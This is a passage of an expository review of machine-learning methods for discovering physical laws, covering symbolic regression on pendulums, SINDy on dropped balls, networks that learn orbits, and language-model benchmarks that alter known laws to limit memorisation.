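Schmidt and Lipson acknowledge this, writing that the choice of variables gives some control over the type of law found. The results also depended on the range of motion in the data. Fast, chaotic swings of the double pendulum led the program to conservation of angular momentum, which is roughly true when the arms move so fast that gravity hardly matters. Gentle swings led it to approximations that hold only at small angles. The program found the exact form of the energy law only when the researchers combined the two kinds of data, and the search took 30 to 40 hours. Starting from terms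 found in the simpler systems cut this to 7 or 8 hours.

Without sine and cosine, the program produced ω² + 9.71θ² − 0.70θ⁴ for the pendulum's energy, where θ is the angle and ω its rate of change. The true energy law expands to ω² + 9.8θ² − 0.82θ⁴ plus smaller terms, so the program's formula is close only for moderate swings.

For each system, the program returned about ten formulas of different lengths, and Schmidt and Lipson chose one by hand. They report that in every experiment, the formula at the sharpest drop in error was an exact theoretical law. The recording of a real double pendulum yielded the form of its energy law, but not how each constant in it combined several masses and lengths. To find that out, they simulated 100 double pendulums with different arms and searched for a formula for each constant.

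### Did the scoring rule already contain mechanics?

Schmidt and Lipson wrote that their program worked "without any prior knowledge about physics, kinematics, or geometry". Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, argue that this appears to be false and that the program's scoring rule, as printed, could not have worked.

The printed rule for systems with more than two variables accounts for y changing along with x, using the relationship between them in the recording. Hillar and Sommer prove that the candidate formula then cancels out of the predicted ratio. Suppose the measured ratio Δx/Δy is 2 at some moment and the candidate is 3x + y. Its rate of change with respect to y is 1 + 3 × 2 = 7, and with respect to x it is 3 + 1 × ½ = 3.5. The predicted ratio is 7/3.5 = 2, which matches the measured ratio exactly. But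 x + y gives 3/1.5, which is also 2. Every formula gets the same perfect score, so the rule cannot guide a search. Hillar and Sommer confirmed this on Schmidt and Lipson's recording of an oscillator.

Since the program did find energy laws, Hillar and Sommer infer that it used a different rule, probably the plain ratio from the spring example, applied to one pair of variables at a time. They object that this version has physics built into it. With one choice of sign, the rule follows from Hamilton's equations, which a Hamiltonian network uses to calculate motion from a single energy function. With the opposite sign, it becomes Newton's second law for a force that comes from a potential energy. Schmidt and Lipson say in their supplement that they changed signs to search for different types of law.

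For a single car, the objection is weak. If any formula f(x, v) stays constant, calculus alone requires that

v · ∂f/∂x + a · ∂f/∂v = 0

This is the rule that Hillar and Sommer trace to Hamilton's equations, but it requires no assumptions about forces. The objection is stronger for two cars joined by a spring. Conservation only requires the terms for both cars to add up to zero, whereas a rule based on one car's position and velocity requires that car's terms to cancel by themselves. They do so only because the spring's force is the slope of its potential energy.

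However, the comment's proposed rule does not explain how the program scored formulas for the double pendulum, its most impressive case. The energy of a double pendulum includes the product of the two angular velocities, so the terms for one arm do not generally cancel, even in perfect data.

The journal *Science* rejected the comment. A bibliography entry for an earlier version of the comment, *On the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"* (2009), refers to a rebuttal by Schmidt from the same year. In a later award entry, Schmidt and Lipson repeated the claim that the system had no prior knowledge of physics, geometry or kinematics.

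That claim is too strong whatever the scoring rule was. The researchers projected the markers onto the plane in which the pendulum swings and used geometry to calculate the angles of its arms. They also gave velocities to the program when they wanted energy laws. They did show that a search can find the right formula in real, slightly damped motion if people supply suitable variables. ConservNet, the neural network that looks for constant outputs, later used one of their double-pendulum recordings but did not produce a formula.

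### Ten balls dropped from a bridge

*Discovery of Physics from Data* uses much rougher recordings. In June 2013, experimenters dropped balls, twice each, from a bridge in Vancouver about 35 metres above the landing site. They filmed the falls at 15 frames per second with a hand-held iPad. Ten balls gave usable data: a golf ball, a baseball, a tennis ball, a volleyball, two basketballs and four whiffle balls (light plastic balls with holes).

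The camera shook, the wind may have affected some drops, and the range finder for the bridge's height was accurate only to within half a metre. The researchers wanted to imitate the start of an investigation, before anyone knows which disturbances to remove. Galileo, by contrast, rolled balls down ramps, probably because he understood that air resistance would complicate free fall.

The team estimated the random error in each height at roughly 3.5 to 6.5 centimetres. With an error of 5 centimetres and 15 readings per second, an acceleration calculated from the central second difference has a random error of about 28 m/s², nearly three times the acceleration due to gravity. The team therefore smoothed the data over a window of 35 readings, although an average fall had only about 49.

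They then ran SINDy with ten candidate terms, consisting of a constant and all products of up to three factors of height x and velocity v. When SINDy fitted each ball separately, most of the equations contained a false height term. For the tennis ball's first drop, for example, one cutoff gave

a = −14.9 + 0.11x − 0.29v

This mistake is easy to make with data from a single fall. The ball passes each height at only one speed, so an effect of height is hard to tell from an effect of speed.

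The remedy was to require all the balls to share the same terms, a constraint called group sparsity. The program fits each ball separately, then adds up the sizes of each term's coefficients across all ten balls. If the total is below a cutoff, it drops the term for every ball, refits and repeats. The coefficients can still differ from ball to ball. This left only a constant and a velocity term, which correspond to gravity and air resistance:

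| Ball | Acceleration, first drop (m/s²) | Acceleration, second drop (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | −9.34 + 0.05v | −9.44 − 0.03v |
| Baseball | −8.51 + 0.14v | −7.56 + 0.14v |
| Tennis ball | −9.08 − 0.13v | −8.64 − 0.12v |
| Blue basketball | −6.71 + 0.15v | −7.50 + 0.07v |
| White whiffle ball | −9.81 − 0.56v | −9.79 − 0.48v |

The terms are plausible, but many of their coefficients are not. Upward is positive, so a falling ball has a negative velocity and drag should have a negative coefficient. For the baseball and the basketball it is positive, which would mean the air pulled them down. The constants should all be close to −9.8, but they average −8.5 across the 20 drops. Random errors would tend to cancel over that many drops, so the difference points to a systematic error. As the researchers note, one would infer from the data alone that each ball has its own gravity.

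The choice of balls also affected the result. The four whiffle balls account for about three quarters of the total size of the velocity coefficients. With only the other six balls, the velocity term in these final equations would have fallen below the cutoff, and the program would have dropped air resistance.

Even the form of the drag law is doubtful. During most of each fall, the balls moved fast enough for drag to grow roughly with the square of the speed, but the program's equation used a term proportional to speed. When the researchers added a small v² term to simulated falls, the program left it out even when the data had no noise, because the coefficient was below the cutoff. Lowering the cutoff brought in false terms as well.

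Testing the models' predictions did not settle the question either. The team trained models on one drop and used them to predict the ball's height 2.8 seconds into the other. Adding drag to constant acceleration clearly improved the predictions, but adding a v² term made little difference. The researchers suggest that a denser fluid, or a large ball with little mass, would make the missing effect easier to see, but SINDy cannot propose such an experiment itself.

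Group sparsity worked much better on simulated balls with drag proportional to velocity. It found the right terms and their approximate sizes even when the simulated data had random errors of up to half a metre, about ten times those in the real recordings. Comparing objects clearly helps, but it did not give accurate constants for the real balls dropped from the bridge.

### Counting variables in video

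In the bridge experiment, people chose in advance to measure height. Chen and colleagues instead wanted a program to work out the number of variables from video alone. They compiled videos of nine systems, including pendulums, a lava lamp and flames.

Their neural network takes two consecutive frames and predicts the next two. Partway through, it compresses them into a much shorter list, for instance 64 numbers. Only four variables are needed to describe a double pendulum's state, so the lists for a double pendulum should lie on a four-dimensional surface within the 64-dimensional space.

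The program estimates the dimension of this surface from the distances between neighbouring points. If the points lie along a line, doubling the search radius doubles the number of neighbours. On a two-dimensional surface it gives four times as many, and in four dimensions 16 times as many. A second network then compresses the 64 numbers to a number of variables equal to the estimated dimension.

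Chen and colleagues reported two variables for a single pendulum, four for a rigid double pendulum and six for an elastic one, all correct. However, they had rounded the estimates to the nearest even number because positions and velocities come in pairs. That assumption comes from mechanics, although they claimed to use no prior knowledge. The rounding also hides how close each estimate was to the correct number.

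*Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024), which presents a competing method, gives unrounded figures for both approaches:

| System | True number | Earlier approach | Competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 2.15 | 2.17 |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 3.52 | 4.02 |
| Elastic pendulum | 6 | 4.46 | 6.00 |

Rounding to an even number gives the correct count for the double pendulum, but it would turn 4.46 into 4 instead of the 6 that Chen and colleagues obtained for their elastic double pendulum. The count therefore seems to depend on how the network is trained, and for an unfamiliar system, nobody would know which count to trust.

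The compressed variables improved long predictions. When the network fed its own output back in through the 64 numbers, its pictures of a double pendulum soon became blurred or showed only the background. When it used four variables instead, the pendulum stayed recognizable for longer. Ordinary pixel comparison did not reveal this advantage, because a blank background can score better than a clear picture of a pendulum in slightly the wrong place. Chen and colleagues so checked whether image-processing software could still measure the pendulum in each predicted frame.

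The method does not identify the physical quantities its four variables represent. Chen and colleagues trained another network to translate the variables into familiar quantities, using known values for 30% of the data. For the rigid double pendulum, the translated angles were off by about 10 degrees and the angular velocities by about 90 to 130 degrees per second. The variables contain much of the right information, but the translation depended on values that people supplied.

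An equation finder would have trouble with the earlier approach's variables too, because it needs variables that change smoothly. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* reports that these variables jump suddenly during a single video. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) found that such variables give a "highly disorganized" picture of the motion unless the training requires smoothness.

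### Gravity and masses from planetary orbits

Planets are easier to study than falling balls in that no air slows them down. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) used 33 years of positions and velocities from NASA's Horizons service, at 30-minute intervals, for 31 bodies including the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. They calculated accelerations from changes in velocity, trained their model on the first 30 years and kept the last three for testing.

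Their method first trains a neural network to predict the accelerations, then looks for a formula that describes what the network has learned. Each body has one adjustable number, which stays the same throughout the recording. The first stage works as follows:

1. For each of the 465 pairs of bodies, the network takes the displacement between them and their two adjustable numbers, and returns a force.
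2. The program applies that force to one body and the opposite force to the other.
3. It adds up the forces on each body and divides the total by the body's number to get an acceleration.
4. It compares this with the recorded acceleration, then adjusts the network and the numbers together.

Because the program divides force by the adjustable number, that number acts as the mass. Doubling all the masses and forces would leave every acceleration unchanged, so the researchers fixed the Sun's mass at 1. They also randomly rotated the solar system data during training, because the planets lie almost in one plane and the network might otherwise have treated that plane as special.

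In the second stage, PySR, the evolutionary program described earlier, searched for a formula that reproduced 500 of the network's forces. It had the four arithmetic operations, and the researchers supplied the distance r between the bodies as an extra input. After it had tried more than 100 million formulas, the one with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity was

F = −G · M₁M₂ · **r** / r³

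where **r** is the displacement from one body to the other, M₁ and M₂ are their masses, and G is a constant that the program also estimated. Dividing the displacement by r³ leaves a force that falls with the square of the distance, so this is Newton's law of gravitation.

Lemos and colleagues state plainly that this was possible only because they built in other parts of mechanics:

| Part of the theory | Where it came from |
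|---|---|
| Acceleration equals force divided by mass | Built in |
| Two bodies exert equal and opposite forces | Built in |
| Forces from several bodies add up | Built in |
| Only relative positions matter | Built in |
| All directions are equivalent | Encouraged by random rotations |
| Force is proportional to both masses | Found |
| Force falls with the square of the distance | Found |
| Masses of the planets and moons | Found, relative to the Sun |

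The masses are perhaps the most interesting result, because the positions and velocities from Horizons do not include them. The first estimates were off by 9.1% on average. When the researchers replaced the network with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%. With these masses, the formula predicted the three held-out years about as well as Newtonian gravity with the correct masses. The network's predictions began to drift after several months.

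Some masses were much harder to find than others. A planet's own mass cancels out of its acceleration because the gravitational force on it is proportional to its mass, so its mass can be inferred only from its pull on other bodies. Venus has no moon, and even at its closest it pulls on Earth with only about one thirty-thousandth of the Sun's pull. The network's squared relative error averaged about 0.2% over all bodies, which corresponds to errors of about 4% in acceleration, so pulls this small were easily lost. The estimates were also poor for small moons such as Phoebe and Nereid. Similarly, the recording of one ball on one spring did not determine the ball's mass.

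Another objection is that, although Lemos and colleagues call the orbits observed and the data noisy, nobody measures the positions of 31 bodies every 30 minutes. *The JPL Planetary and Lunar Ephemerides DE440 and DE441* (Park, Folkner and colleagues, 2021) explains that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory produces tables of planetary positions by fitting numerically integrated orbits to observations from the ground and from spacecraft. These orbits are solutions of equations of motion that already include gravity.

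The orbits closely follow the real solar system, so the study is more than an ordinary simulation. But the fitting had already removed most of the irregularities in the measurements. Working from the original telescope and radio readings would be considerably harder.

### Forces that are not equal and opposite

An assumption that helps in one system can rule out the right answer in another. A dusty plasma is a gas of ions and electrons with small charged particles floating in it. When ions stream past one particle, they can gather behind it and attract a second particle downstream, which need not pull back equally hard. Newton's third law still holds for the whole system because the plasma carries the missing momentum, but it fails for the two particles alone, so a method that assumes equal and opposite forces between them cannot recover the correct law.

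The network used by Lemos and colleagues required the forces between two particles to be equal and opposite, so it could not represent unequal forces. If two particles of equal mass exerted forces of 2 units and 1 unit on each other, an ordinary least-squares fit with this constraint would give 1.5 units for both, and more data would not correct the error.

Researchers at Emory University studied such a system in *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas* (2023). They tracked the particles in a laboratory plasma and trained a model that allowed two particles to exert unequal forces on each other. The fitted forces were unequal, and the team reported corrections to accepted theory about the particles' charges and about how the force between them weakens with distance. The physicists had chosen what kinds of force the model could represent, and the strength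 of the forces and how they varied were learned from the data. Two of the physicists both ran the experiment and helped develop the machine-learning theory. *Nonreciprocal interactions drive intermittent melting of Coulomb clusters* (2026), which cites the Emory work, is also about unequal forces in small clusters of charged particles.

The Emory study is the only one of these five to report something physicists did not already know, which also makes it the hardest to check. When Schmidt and Lipson's paper appeared, the science writer Philip Ball (2009) asked whether a model's rules reflect the real world or only resemble it by coincidence. Rules found for a pendulum can be checked against a textbook, but for the dusty plasma the evidence has to come from further measurements, such as determining the same particle's mass or charge in two different ways.

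## Whether networks that predict motion have learned the law behind it

Lemos and colleagues built much of Newtonian mechanics into the network they used to find the law of gravitation. A general-purpose network can learn to predict orbits without this built-in knowledge. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a network also learns about force. They compared this to the step from Kepler, whose geometry predicted planets' positions, to Newton, whose laws explained the orbits and also solved other problems.

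### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems of one to ten planets and recorded positions once a week or once every six months. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict each position from the earlier ones. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. At 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

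They then fine-tuned the network to predict forces by continuing its training on a small set of new examples. For the real solar system, they gave it 1% of the forces, and it predicted the rest badly. A simple program called an "oracle" did well. It received the true masses, positions and velocities and looked up the two most similar labelled cases.

For a larger test, they fine-tuned the network on the strength of the force in 9,000 simulated systems. PySR then searched for a formula that matched the network's predictions for other systems, using five samples of 1,000 predictions. Here r is the distance, m₁ the planet's mass and m₂ the star's:

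| Source | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| Sample 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

From the oracle's predictions, PySR recovered Newton's law every time.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but the formulas look more like failed fits. Three of the five leave out the distance. The formula from sample 2 is practically a constant, because the simulated planets have at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass. If the predictions follow no simple rule, PySR returns whichever formula happens to fit slightly better, and that formula can change from sample to sample.

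The comparison with the oracle is also uneven, because the force depends on the planet's own mass, which the network cannot infer from the positions but the oracle was given. The researchers partly made up for this by adding two labelled moments from every test system to the training data. Missing masses cannot be the whole problem, though, because the network also failed in the solar-system test, where the researchers rescaled each planet's forces to remove its mass from the task. When they trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, which do affect the motion, PySR still returned an incorrect force law, proportional to m₁/exp(r).

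Three general language models from 2025 did poorly too. For each of five solar systems, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro received 450 positions of a planet and the force at only ten of them. The prompt called the forces "outcomes" without explaining what they were. Anyone who recognizes gravity can easily calculate the missing forces. In the example prompt, the planet is about 27 astronomical units from the Sun (27 times Earth's distance) and the outcome is 0.0000291. Multiplying this by the squared distance gives 0.0212, and dividing 0.0212 by any other squared distance gives the missing value at that distance. Newton's law appeared many times in the models' training text, as The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* points out, but they mostly failed to apply it.

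### The inductive bias probe

A bad force prediction might only mean that force is hard to learn from a few examples. Vafa and colleagues therefore devised a broader test. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to fill gaps in data in one way rather than another, and the probe compares this tendency with the law in question:

1. Describe each moment of an orbit by its Newtonian state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
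2. Invent 100 small tasks, each with 100 examples, in which the correct output is a weighted sum of the numbers in the state.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each task.
4. Have all 100 copies predict outputs for the same new orbits.
5. Measure how similar the predictions are for each pair of orbits, and compare this with an oracle that works from the state itself.

The network should give nearly the same output for two orbits in nearly the same state, whatever the task. It often gave different outputs for such orbits, and it gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states. The probe doesn't require interpreting the network's internal values, but the tester has to specify the law in advance.

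A similar experiment with the board game Othello suggests why a network can predict well without learning the underlying law. Networks trained on game records chose legal moves more than 99% of the time. After fine-tuning, they tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. The networks had kept what they needed to predict the next move but lost some other information about the board. The orbit network also needed little physics to predict well. The simulation left out the pulls between planets, so every orbit was an exact ellipse, and Kepler's geometry was enough for perfect predictions.

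The study shows that a network can predict accurately without learning a reusable force law, but it doesn't rule out that other networks could learn one. The Algorithmic Bridge objects that a larger network might succeed, since the main one had 109 million adjustable parameters, about 10,000 times fewer than the largest language models. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says that even for basic mechanics "there seems to be a long way to go".

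### Kepler's solution or Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had sorted each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins. The network treated these much as a language model treats words, so it began training with no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues tested the trained network with a linear probe, a weighted sum of internal values fitted to match a known quantity. The best match to the true coordinate had an R² of only 0.86, and a network with a poor map of positions cannot calculate distances reliably, let alone forces. In experiments on simple oscillations like the spring's, doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

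The bins also hide the force directly. Each is about 0.014 astronomical units wide. In a week, the Sun's pull shifts Earth by about that distance from the position it would reach if it continued in a straight line through its last two positions. For Neptune the shift is about 900 times smaller, so the force's effect is visible only over a long stretch of its orbit.

Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with ordinary coordinates. Errors then built up until the predicted planets fell into the Sun or flew away, but adding random noise to the input positions during training largely cured this. The new network predicted better than the one with bins at every amount of data tested. It still fitted ellipses instead of calculating forces. What changed that was the number of past positions it could use:

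| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse's shape |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

Two positions favour Newton's solution because the central second difference links three successive positions to the acceleration. A network that has only the last two must therefore supply the acceleration to predict the next one. This makes the high R² less surprising, since the acceleration can be recovered from the two inputs and any accurate prediction. Limiting the input to two positions also builds in part of Newtonian mechanics, the assumption that earlier history does not matter. The limit works here because every simulated star had the same mass. In the original study the star's mass varied tenfold, and two positions are not enough to determine how strongly a particular star pulls.

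The network that fitted ellipses made better long-range predictions because it was less sensitive to noise. Choosing the network with the lower prediction error would therefore have favored the one that represented force less well. Liu and colleagues speculate that a force-based network would cope better with situations unlike its training data, which would be the best reason to want one.

### Did fine-tuning erase the physics?

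Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the original transformer had learned about force and that fine-tuning destroyed the evidence. They repeated the orbit study and compared ways of extracting the force on 50 test sets outside the training range:

| Method | Correlation with true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 24.5% |
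| Linear probe on the positions alone | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

After full fine-tuning, the network's deeper layers carried less information about speed and distance. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. That explanation fits the solar-system test, but the 9,000 systems Vafa and colleagues used to get their strange formulas had a wide range of star masses.

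The unchanged network did not yield Newton's law either. The best formula PySR extracted with the linear probe was 0.1/r² plus a leftover sine term, and the leading term contained neither mass. In a simpler candidate, 1/(1/r + 1.16), the force grows with distance. For Venus, the probe's correlation with the true force fell to about 0.4.

A probe can also find information that the network never uses, which is why Vafa and colleagues tested behaviour instead. But fine-tuning can mislead too, by teaching the network a quantity that it had not already learned. This apparently happened with a simulated supernova. The networks predicted poorly and linear probes found almost nothing, with an average error of 140% at best, but full fine-tuning cut the error to 18%. The orbit network probably held information related to force, but there is no good evidence that it used this information as a general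 law.

A harder behavioural test is to change the conditions of the motion. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, adapted six video generators to predict how a hanging object swings when an earthquake shakes the ceiling. Training rewarded them only for reproducing the videos, not for obeying an equation. One generator, Wan, predicted accurately for unfamiliar shaking, objects and scenes. Given two seconds of earlier video, five of the six followed the true motion of an object that started from 60 degrees. This is better evidence of learned physics than accuracy on more orbits of the same kind, although nobody extracted a law from the generators. *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models from Imposed Structure* (2026) lists a recurring failure of learned simulators, which is that they still apply the law from their training data when used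 to predict what happens under a different one.

### Whether separately trained networks agree

A network's theory would be hard to call a discovery about the world if it depended on the network's random starting values. In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) trained many copies of one network design that differed only in those values. For each physical system, the network learns a function of position and velocity. A final layer, shared by all systems, predicts the acceleration by combining 172 terms built mostly from the function's derivatives.

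The shared layer can encode different theories. For the ball on the spring, with a mass of 1, the network could learn the Hamiltonian ½v² + 2x², which is the energy, or the Lagrangian ½v² − 2x². Both lead to a = −4x if the final layer uses the right signs.

Fu and colleagues first trained 50 networks on each of four systems separately. The main pattern in the terms' contributions correlated strongly between most pairs of networks. Some of this agreement is automatic, because the contributions add up to the predicted acceleration, which is the same for every network that predicts correctly.

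Results from several physical systems are more informative than results from one. A network trained on a spring alone used 42 terms to make its prediction, although one would have been enough. Another, trained on four systems in turn, ended with six or seven terms that worked for all of them. Across 1,000 networks, more than 90% learned something closer to the Hamiltonian than to the Lagrangian when trained only on the spring or the pendulum. As the researchers added gravity, a relativistic spring and two invented systems, most switched to the Lagrangian. On a double pendulum, the Lagrangian matched the learned theory with an R² of 0.97, compared with 0.73 for the Hamiltonian.

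More varied data moved the networks towards one theory, the Lagrangian, but the 172 terms already included the ones it needs. The data also contained velocities rather than the momenta that a Hamiltonian generally requires. Agreement between networks of different designs would be stronger evidence.

### Does an unreadable predictor count as a discovery?

Posner and colleagues call the orbit study the starkest example of the gap between prediction and explanation. They argue that analysing a trained network reveals how the model works, not how the world works, so training must encourage reusable mechanisms. The linguist Noam Chomsky made a similar argument in 2011, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge. He said that enough video of leaves blowing past a window would allow better predictions of the scene than any physicist could make, but that physics advanced by studying idealized cases such as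 balls on frictionless planes. The most persuasive reason to deny that prediction is discovery is that a law can be reused on other problems. Newton's law also applies to tides, comets and spacecraft, while the orbit network could not supply the force even on the planets whose positions it predicted.

The computer scientist Peter Norvig replied to Chomsky that many phenomena are random and that a probabilistic model is the simplest account of them. He was writing about language, but the argument extends to any subject without a compact law. If a discovery there had to be a readable formula, nothing could count as one, not even a predictor that kept working in new situations.

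A formula can also be easy to read without capturing the law behind the data. *Why aren't there more AlphaFolds?* gives the example of Johann Bode's eighteenth-century rule for the distances of the planets from the Sun, which became famous when Uranus was found close to where it predicted. For planets beyond Mercury, the rule is a one-line formula, 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ astronomical units. It gives 19.6 for Uranus, whose true distance is 19.2, but 38.8 for Neptune, whose true distance is 30.1.

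## Language models tested on altered versions of known laws

A language model that returns F = ma when given a table of forces, masses and accelerations may have inferred the law from the table or reproduced it from textbooks in its training data. It may also have combined the two, using a few readings to identify which textbook law applies and then reproducing its formula from the training data.

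To keep language models from answering from memory, benchmark designers have rewritten known equations in unfamiliar forms, removed the names and descriptions that reveal the subject, or altered the law itself so that the remembered version is wrong.

### Rewriting the equation

LLM-SRBench, a benchmark from 2025, has two sets of problems. LSR-Transform, which makes up just under half of the benchmark, rewrites known equations in different mathematical forms, while LSR-Synth combines familiar terms with invented ones. In both, the program receives a finished dataset. *Deliberate Evolution* (2026), which uses LLM-SRBench to test a search method, explains that high scores on older benchmarks may partly reflect memorization.

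One LSR-Transform problem concerns an oscillating system whose average stored energy is

E = ¼mx²(ω² + ω₀²)

where m is the mass, x the amplitude, ω the driving frequency and ω₀ the natural frequency. The problem asks for the mass instead of the energy, so the answer is m = 4E/[x²(ω² + ω₀²)]. Anyone who remembers the first formula needs only a line of algebra to get the second.

OpenAI's o4-mini did this without seeing any measurements. *NewtonBench* reports the same test for the whole LSR-Transform set, in which models received each problem's description but no data. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 2.1% correctly, GPT-4o mini 7.2% and GPT-4.1 35.1%. Rewriting equations therefore becomes less effective at preventing recall as models get better at algebra, and a high score on LSR-Transform could owe a good deal to recall.

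Memory helps less with LSR-Synth because its problems include invented terms that appear in no textbook. A problem might add such a term to the law of the ball on the spring. Li and colleagues chose this set to reduce the help from memory. Their best combination of agent and model recovered only 12.7% of the formulas, compared with 5.2% for PySR. Their language models were fairly small, with 20 to 35 billion parameters.

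Accurate prediction is much easier on these problems than finding the correct formula. In *A-SR*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) count a problem as solved if the predictions are within 1% of the true values after the worst 5% are discarded. By this measure, their system solved an average of 48.3% of the problems across the four sciences in LSR-Synth, but only 27.3% in physics, using a model with only 8 billion parameters. A formula can pass this test while leaving out an invented term, as long as the term changes the output by less than 1%.

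### Removing names and context

If a problem mentions a driving frequency and a natural frequency, a model can probably recognize it as a textbook driven oscillator. Without those terms, the model has to infer the law from the numbers.

In *SR-Scientist* (Xia, Sun and Liu, 2026), the language model not only suggests formulas but also writes code to analyse the data, submits an equation for evaluation and revises it according to the result. A group at Tsinghua University went further in October 2026 with SRHarness, according to the Chinese technology outlet Synced (机器之心, *清华大学AI4S研究新进展*, 2026). SRHarness gives the model ready-made tools for analysis and fitting, keeps a lasting record of each candidate formula and its evidence, and controls when the search continues, branches or restarts.

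The group tested it on LSR-Transform and on a version without scientific context or meaningful variable names. The table also includes Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

| System and language model | Formulas recovered, with names and context | Formulas recovered, without them |
|---|---|---|
| SRHarness, DeepSeek-v4-flash | 93.69% | 72.97% |
| SR-Scientist, DeepSeek-v4-flash | 62.16% | 39.64% |
| Codex, DeepSeek-v4-flash | – | 20.72% |
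| Codex, GPT-5.5 | – | 68.47% |

Both SRHarness and SR-Scientist lost a little over 20 percentage points when the names were removed. Some of that loss reflects legitimate use of the names rather than recall of known laws. Knowing that a column contains an angle is a good reason to try a sine, and a human physicist would use the same hint. But the 72.97% score is more informative, because without the names a model has almost nothing to go on except the data.

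The software around the model mattered as much as the model. With DeepSeek-v4-flash, replacing Codex with SRHarness more than tripled the recovery rate, as did keeping Codex and switching to GPT-5.5. SRHarness's 4.5-point lead over Codex with GPT-5.5 means little, because the complete version of SRHarness varied by more than that on the same kind of problem, scoring 74.5% and 79.3% in separate tests of its components. When the agent had only a code interpreter, the score fell from 79.3% to 67.6%.

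*PHYSGYM* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 97 physics problems in which the amount of prior information is adjustable. The agent chooses its own experiments, up to a fixed quota. At level 1 it sees the full problem description. Level 2 removes the description, level 3 also removes the explanations of the variables, and level 4 replaces their names with labels such as "var_1".

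A pendulum's period, for example, is 2π√(L/g), where L is its length and g the acceleration due to gravity. At level 1, a model could write down the answer without running an experiment. At level 4, it would have to notice that quadrupling var_1 doubles the output and quadrupling var_2 halves it. The hidden equation is the same at every level, so any fall in the success rate measures how much the model depended on the description. The full descriptions can also mention quantities that have no effect on the output, which a model relying on the text might wrongly include. The paper's first tests found distinct patterns of performance across these levels.

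Gravity-Bench, another benchmark from 2025, limits an agent's observations of two simulated bodies orbiting each other, so the agent has to decide when to observe them. Timing matters most for elongated orbits. If the bodies' greatest separation is 19 times their smallest, they move 19 times as fast when closest together as when farthest apart, so evenly spaced observations would mostly record the slow part of the orbit.

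### Altering the law

A model may still recognize a true equation by its shape after the names are removed, so NewtonBench changes the equation itself. It alters 12 laws from different areas of physics in three ways each, with easy, medium and hard versions of each alteration, for a total of 108 altered laws. The agent is tested on each law alone, within a simple system and within a complex one, which makes 324 tasks. It gets ten rounds of experiments, with up to 20 settings in each, and is told that the laws may differ from those of the real universe.

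One series of alterations starts from Newton's law of gravitation:

| Version | Force is proportional to | Effect of doubling one of two equal masses |
|---|---|---|
| Real law | m₁m₂/r² | 2 times the force |
| Easy | m₁m₂/r^1.5 | 2 times |
| Medium | (m₁m₂)²/r^1.5 | 4 times |
| Hard | (m₁ + m₂)²/r^1.5 | 2.25 times |

In the easy version, an agent can find the exponent by keeping the masses fixed and doubling the distance. With both masses set to 2 units, the simulator returned a force of 3.337 × 10⁻⁵ at distance 4 and 1.180 × 10⁻⁵ at distance 8. The force fell by a factor of 2.83, which is 2 to the power 1.5, whereas under the real inverse-square law it would fall by a factor of 4.

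GPT-4.1 collected these readings but still submitted the inverse-square law, because it could not do the arithmetic reliably and fell back on the familiar formula despite the data. With a code interpreter, it tried 71 exponents between 0.5 and 4 and correctly chose 1.5. In the blind test, GPT-4.1 and two other models scored zero on NewtonBench, even with a hint that the law was altered.

In the other tasks, the agent cannot measure the output of the altered law directly. One of them alters the formula for the speed of sound in a gas, √(γRT/M), where T is the temperature, M the molar mass, R the gas constant and γ a property of the gas. An easy alteration replaces T with T². In the simple system, the agent sets γ, T, M and the distance d to a wall, sends out a pulse of sound, and receives only the time t until the echo returns.

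Suppose the wall is 100 metres away and the echo takes 0.5 seconds. The sound has travelled 200 metres, so its speed is 400 m/s. If doubling the temperature cuts the echo time to 0.25 seconds, the speed has risen to 800 m/s and is therefore proportional to T. Under the real law, it would rise to only 566 m/s. The designers supply the principle behind t = 2d/v, so the agent can always calculate the speed from the echo time. They prove that, under their assumptions, a finite number of noiseless experiments is enough to solve every task.

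Some of the altered laws would be strange in any universe. In one version of gravity, the force depends on only one of the masses, so the two bodies cannot pull equally on each other. In some heat laws, the amount of heat grows without limit as the temperature difference approaches zero. A physicist would normally rule out such laws in advance, so good physical judgement can be a handicap in these tests. The alterations protect against memorized answers, but they also make some of the knowledge that helps with real discovery less useful.

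### Scores, noise and the code interpreter

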